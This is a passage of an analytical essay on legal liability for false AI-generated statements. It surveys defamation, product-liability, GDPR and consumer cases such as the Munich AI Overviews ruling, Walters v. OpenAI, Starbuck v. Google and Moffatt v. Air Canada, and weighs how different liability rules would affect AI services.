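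The rise in fabricated references shows that some researchers have become less careful, but loss of credit is an unlikely cause. Topaz's team found the sharpest increase in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread, and biomedical researchers don't earn their living from visits to their papers. The tools made it much easier to produce a reference list without reading anything, so carelessness saves more work than it used to. That weakens the reason to be careful in the reputation condition, even if authors have as much to lose as before.

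The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries, who expected visits from search engines to fall by another 43% within three years. They planned to respond by concentrating on original reporting and video, according to the University of Oxford. The plan makes commercial sense because original reporting is harder for a chatbot to replace, but such reporting also costs more, and publishers will have less money to pay for it.

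A direct test would compare publishers that lost many search visitors with similar ones that lost few, and count the errors in their stories before and after the loss. Researchers would have to check the stories themselves or ask the people quoted in them, as Maier did with the ten American newspapers. Counting published corrections wouldn't be enough, because an outlet with fewer readers to report errors could publish fewer corrections while making more mistakes.

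## Court cases on who answers for a model's false statement

Surveys show whom people would blame for an AI error, but courts decide who must withdraw a false statement or pay for the harm it caused. They start from rules that judges and lawmakers developed for books, drugs and newspapers.

### Publishers of dangerous advice

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had identified using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Putnam in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

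The plaintiffs argued that the book was a defective product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every possible precaution. The court limited this rule to physical things, excluding ideas and expression. It feared that people would stop sharing what they know if they had to pay for any injury that followed.

The plaintiffs also argued that Putnam had been negligent, meaning that it had not taken reasonable care. The court ruled that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. It also declined to require a warning, because Putnam would have had to check the book to know what to warn readers about. Other American courts had already ruled the same way in cases involving a nursing student who tried a remedy from her textbook and a reader who died while following a diet from a book.

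Several courts had held, however, that a chart for pilots is a product, so its maker can be strictly liable for an error such as leaving out the highest ground near a landing site. The Ninth Circuit accepted these rulings and compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

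This distinction was already hard to defend in 1991, since pilots and mushroom hunters both depend on a description of nature for their safety. It is even harder to apply to a chatbot, which is software but produces text.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 in a case against Krone, an Austrian newspaper publisher. A health column recommended putting grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the printed newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and not one of the newspaper's physical characteristics.

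Both rulings protect a company that passes on somebody else's advice. The mushroom hunters could identify the two British authors, and the horseradish column also had a human author. If a model writes the advice, there may be no outside author to sue.

A publisher can also take on more responsibility than the law requires. The Ninth Circuit mentioned a case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. An AI company that advertised that its medical answers had been checked might face a similar argument.

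### When a doctor stands in between

A drug maker normally has to warn about its product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states follow, it can meet this duty by warning the prescribing doctor, who then decides what the risk means for a particular patient.

Lawsuits therefore often depend on what the maker told doctors. A teaching summary by Whitney describes *Plummer v. Lederle*, a case about an oral polio vaccine that could infect people close to the person vaccinated. One of the maker's warnings called this risk extremely low but, unlike its 1979 warning, didn't estimate the number of cases. It also didn't advise doctors to consider a different vaccine for people who had never been vaccinated. A jury awarded the plaintiff $3.2 million, and both sides appealed.

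The rule that a drug maker generally need only warn the doctor makes sense because the doctor has training, knows the patient and can be sued for a careless decision. Some courts make exceptions when these reasons don't apply. A maker may have to warn patients directly if a mass vaccination program gives its vaccine without a doctor assessing each patient. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court made another exception for drugs that companies advertise to consumers.

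A chatbot that answers patients has no license and usually hasn't seen their medical records, so it is poorly suited to the doctor's role. A developer would have a better case if it sold its model only to doctors and warned them clearly about the model's weaknesses. The warning would still have to be specific enough to act on, such as "This tool often fails to recognize retracted trials" rather than "AI can make mistakes."

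### Google's own words in Munich

A regional court in Munich has issued the most detailed ruling on AI answers so far (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publisher to companies accused of tricking people into subscriptions, listed warning signs of the supposed scam and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills.

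The overview's first source, a law firm's warning about other companies, didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims.

Google relied on earlier decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine operator doesn't have to check the pages it links to and has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. On May 28, 2026, the Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It treated the overview as Google's own statement, partly because Google's AI had written it in its own words, with its own structure and conclusions.

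The court gave more weight to the fact that none of the linked pages made the damaging connection, so the publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages for it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods could hold nobody responsible. The ruling solves this by treating the company that runs the system as the producer of its statements.

Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a person who makes a false statement isn't excused because readers could have disproved it. German law already applies this principle to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The judges added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if everyone had to check every link. Pew's browsing data support this point, since people clicked a source in an overview on only about 1% of visits.

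The case also shows how hard it can be to get a correction. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it couldn't handle complaints at that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

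Google argued that this change had removed the need for an order. The judges disagreed because the company hadn't made a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims came back. They thought Google's algorithms might produce the claims again, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains. That is a reasonable concern, since experiments on unlearning found that a claim could reappear when someone worded the question differently.

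Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it violates the order. But the court rejected the publishers' complaint about an alleged link to a debt collector, because the allegation wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it.

The order is also temporary and awards no compensation. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

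### Disagreement among German courts

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI systems produce. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied the law on personality rights, which covers attacks on reputation, to a chatbot's invented claim. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar responsibility on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

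A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion four days after the Munich decision. In LG Berlin II (2026), a trademark owner argued that a search company was responsible for the use of the owner's marks in AI summaries because the company controlled the algorithms and decided how to display the results. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court rejected the claims. The court reasoned that users understand such a summary as information from other websites, and that the company supplies only the technical framework.

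The two decisions don't directly contradict each other, because the Berlin case concerned whether a company had used a trademark in its own commercial communication, while the Munich publishers complained of false accusations. But the courts made opposite assumptions about how people read an AI summary. The Munich court's assumption fits an overview that invents a claim, and the Berlin court's fits one that accurately condenses its sources. An appeals court could therefore make liability depend on whether the linked pages support the statement. Traceability would then matter legally, because a company whose answers linked accurately to their sources could show where its claims came from.

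### Two American defamation suits

American law makes it harder for plaintiffs, especially public figures, to win damages for a false statement. The US Supreme Court has required public officials since 1964, and other public figures since 1967, to prove "actual malice", meaning that the person responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A plaintiff suing a company must prove this about the people there who were responsible for the statement. A model has no state of mind in the legal sense, so the plaintiff has to find someone at the company who knew what the model was producing.

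Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, soon worked out that the accusation was false and never published it.

The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. The judge found that a reasonable reader in these circumstances would not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact, and that the journalist hadn't believed it. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. The judge said this general knowledge was not enough, because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Walters also failed to show negligence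 or any actual loss.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. On July 24, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). His complaint lists 22 statements generated by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of sexual assault and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man. Google hasn't argued that any of them are true.

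Judge Adams didn't find Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual claims and ask whether he could conceivably win. Some of Starbuck's claims are unlikely to survive scrutiny. He says, for example, that Google's AI showed falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 people, a figure he got from the AI's own output. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a system he describes as constantly wrong. Adams held only that the figure might be true. A chatbot can generate such a number without access to records of other people's conversations, so the figure is weak evidence unless Google's own data confirm it.

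The same problem affects what Starbuck calls the AI's admission that Google deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics Google's executives disliked. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses this theory and calls it "sensational," quoting the ruling. Adams allowed the theory to proceed because no one had yet examined how Starbuck obtained the AI's answer.

His complaints to Google are better evidence. In December 2023 he wrote publicly to Google and its chief executive about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and an employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received two letters from him, dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared.

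If those letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could stop them, Google's failure to act could support a finding of actual malice. The court hasn't seen the letters, so nobody outside the case knows whether they did. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck earlier sued Meta over a similar chatbot error, then dropped the case.

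*Walters* and *Starbuck* both suggest that an AI company faces little legal risk the first time its model makes a false statement about an American public figure, but that the risk grows once that person complains. The law may therefore follow the same pattern as the responsibility gap, which shrinks after someone reports a mistake.

### The company that deploys the chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

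A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

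The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the court's reasoning would also apply to a hospital or bank that puts a licensed model on its website. The patient or customer can complain to an organization they already deal with, and that organization can try to recover any compensation it pays from the developer if its contract allows.

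The case was easy in one respect because Air Canada sets its own fares, so it both produced the correct information and deployed the chatbot. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't write the medical guidelines or news reports that the chatbot describes, and most users don't rely on the chatbot to state the developer's own policies.

### Whose information it is

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American websites from many lawsuits. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post.

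The law doesn't protect a company from claims about information that it helped to create. A chatbot is closest to passing on someone else's information when it copies a sentence from a website, and looks more like a creator when it combines ten pages into a new accusation. A developer could reply that the model's output always derives from other people's text and the user's prompt, but a newspaper article based on interviews also derives from other people's words.

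The *Starbuck* ruling doesn't settle the issue, because Google sought dismissal only on the grounds that Starbuck hadn't properly alleged financial harm, publication to other people or actual malice. Google also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. The Munich court considered the European version of the question under the EU's Digital Services Act. It denied Google the protection for companies that host other people's content because it had already decided that the content was Google's own.

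### Warnings and fault

Warnings helped OpenAI against Walters because the court had evidence of what the journalist had seen and how he had reacted. Adams would not yet consider Google's warnings because the court didn't know their wording, how prominent they were or who had seen them. The Munich judges noted that the overview itself contained no sign that it might be unreliable.

A general warning also conflicts with how companies promote these products. Hardly anyone would have a reason to use a chatbot that came with a warning not to believe any of its answers. A warning attached to a specific doubtful claim would be more useful to readers and might be a better defense in court.

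The four main cases differ most in what the injured party had to show about the company's conduct.

| Case | Complaint | Fault required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google | False accusations in an AI Overview | None, for an order to stop | Temporary order against Google; appeal announced |
| Walters v. OpenAI | False accusation in a chatbot answer | Actual malice, or at least negligence | OpenAI won |
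| Starbuck v. Google | False accusations by several AI tools | Actual malice | Dismissal refused; no finding of liability |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice about a fare | Negligence | Airline had to pay |

The Munich and Georgia rulings differ in large part because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop making a false statement, and German law allows such an order even if nobody was careless. Walters, in Georgia, wanted money, so the court looked at OpenAI's fault and his loss. In most American states, a private person has to prove only negligence in a defamation case, and might do better than either Walters or Starbuck.

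Negligence is still hard to define for a language model. Every developer knows its model will make some mistakes, so an error alone doesn't prove a lack of care. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the company had skipped an inexpensive precaution that its competitors used. Checks against retraction databases could become such a precaution once enough products have them.

### A legal duty to correct

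The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving people a right to have a model corrected. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 lets a person demand that an organization correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Article 19 then requires the organization to report the correction to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Journals have no equivalent duty to pass on corrections when they retract a paper.

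The right to have false personal data corrected is hard to enforce when the error comes from a model's weights. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

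Regulators have also disagreed about what corrections a person can demand. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, so the right to correction applies to a chatbot's answers but not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded later that year that whether a model stores personal data must be assessed case by case.

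The commissioner's position might still be enough for most people, who care about what a chatbot tells others about them. A developer could comply without editing the model's weights, by checking answers about a named person against a list of corrections before users see the answers. The check would have to catch the false claim in every wording and language.

Companies can't use this right because it protects only living people, so the Munich court had to decide the publishers' case under ordinary German law. The GDPR also doesn't cover facts that aren't about a person, so a scientist couldn't use it to correct a false statement about superconductors. She could use it to demand a correction if a chatbot generated a false claim that she had fabricated data, as Gemma did when describing the retraction of the superconductivity paper.

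A correction may also come quickly without a lawsuit. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes an illustrator who drew a picture for a newspaper story about the murder of a three-year-old girl. Google's AI summary confused the illustrator's credit with the suspect's name and called the illustrator the alleged murderer. Google corrected this soon afterwards, but some people will already have read the false version, and defamation law did not require Google to find them.

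### The misled reader

Defamation and data protection laws help the person a false statement is about, but not someone who follows bad advice. If a patient reads in a ChatGPT answer that a retracted treatment works, the statement may harm the patient without damaging anybody's reputation.

Such a patient would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that relying on the answer caused an injury. The rule from the mushroom case makes the duty hard to prove in the United States, although Putnam's best argument was that it hadn't written the book. Causation can be just as hard, since the patient may have read other sources or already been ill.

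Courts are starting to receive these cases. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says this led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. These are allegations, but a recorded conversation followed by a serious injury gives him more evidence than most misled readers have.

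Someone who receives a wrong scientific answer usually has even less to sue over. The person who asked about soy labels lost some time at most. A student who builds a thesis on a retracted paper may lose months of work, but courts are often reluctant to compensate a loss that involves no injury or property damage. The same error can cause many people small losses without giving any of them a reason to sue.

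The EU's new Product Liability Directive could help those who suffer physical harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely. A company can't exclude this liability with a disclaimer, although its warnings may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

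But the directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, and gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. If a chatbot gives a wrong medical answer, the developer could therefore argue that the answer is information, like the horseradish tip. The patient could argue that the software is the product and is defective because it produces dangerous answers, like a compass that points the wrong way.

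The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool built to calculate drug doses, which everyone expects to give one correct result, than for a general chatbot that summarizes a medical debate. The Krone decision doesn't settle the matter, because a newspaper's paper and ink had nothing to do with the bad advice, whereas a chatbot's answer comes directly from the way its software works.

Even read broadly, the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. A system already on the market before the directive applies generally remains under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

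### Whether liability would remove useful services

Some critics fear that companies will respond to liability by withdrawing their products. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that no company can guarantee correct AI answers. Google could switch off its overviews in Germany and still offer a search engine, but a chatbot company whose whole product is AI answers might have to leave the country. The article also quotes security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable.

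The strength of this objection depends on the liability rule. For example, suppose a company earns $8 million a year from health answers worth $50 million to users. Errors in these answers cause $13 million of harm. A check for retracted and unsupported claims would cost $1 million and prevent $3 million of the harm, and nobody knows how to prevent the remaining $10 million.

| Rule | Company's costs | Company's profit | Harm to users |
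|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $8 million | $13 million |
| Liability for negligence | $1 million for the check | $7 million | $10 million |
| Strict liability | $1 million for the check and $10 million in compensation | −$3 million | $10 million, compensated |

Without liability, the company has no financial reason to run a check that would be worth three times its cost. If it is liable for negligence, it runs the check, because a court would probably consider skipping it careless. Under strict liability, it loses money and closes the service, even though the answers do users far more good than harm.

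Strict liability has an advantage missing from the table, which is that a company has a reason to look for new ways to prevent the remaining $10 million of harm if it has to pay for it. A company that is liable only when it fails to take reasonable care has no such reason once it has met that standard. Under strict liability, the company could also stay open if it could charge users more than $3 million extra for a service that compensates them when it goes wrong. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for expensive professional tools than for free chatbots, whose developers collect only a small part of what the answers are worth.

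Google's lawyers told the Munich judges that liability could make AI search impossible, but the judges found that they had neither explained nor supported this claim. The judges also noted that people can search the web without AI Overviews. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

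Companies might also keep a service open but make it less useful, much as credit rating agencies became more cautious after Congress increased their liability. Grünecker warns that companies could moderate too strictly if every generated sentence counts as their own statement. A chatbot might then refuse to tell readers about a real fraud because the accused business could sue.

A duty that begins with a complaint would reduce this risk. The Munich judges considered such a limit but didn't have to decide on it, because the publishers had already complained. They thought Google could reasonably compare a disputed overview with its source pages. Checking only the claims that someone has challenged takes far less work than checking every answer in advance.

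This approach works only if someone notices the error and has a reason to report it. A defamed publisher will, but a patient who receives an answer based on a retracted trial may never learn of the error. Lawmakers could partly fix this by treating a journal's public retraction notice as a complaint to every developer whose product gives medical answers. The developer would then have a fixed period to stop its product from presenting the paper as sound, and a patient harmed after that deadline could point to a specific duty the company had broken.
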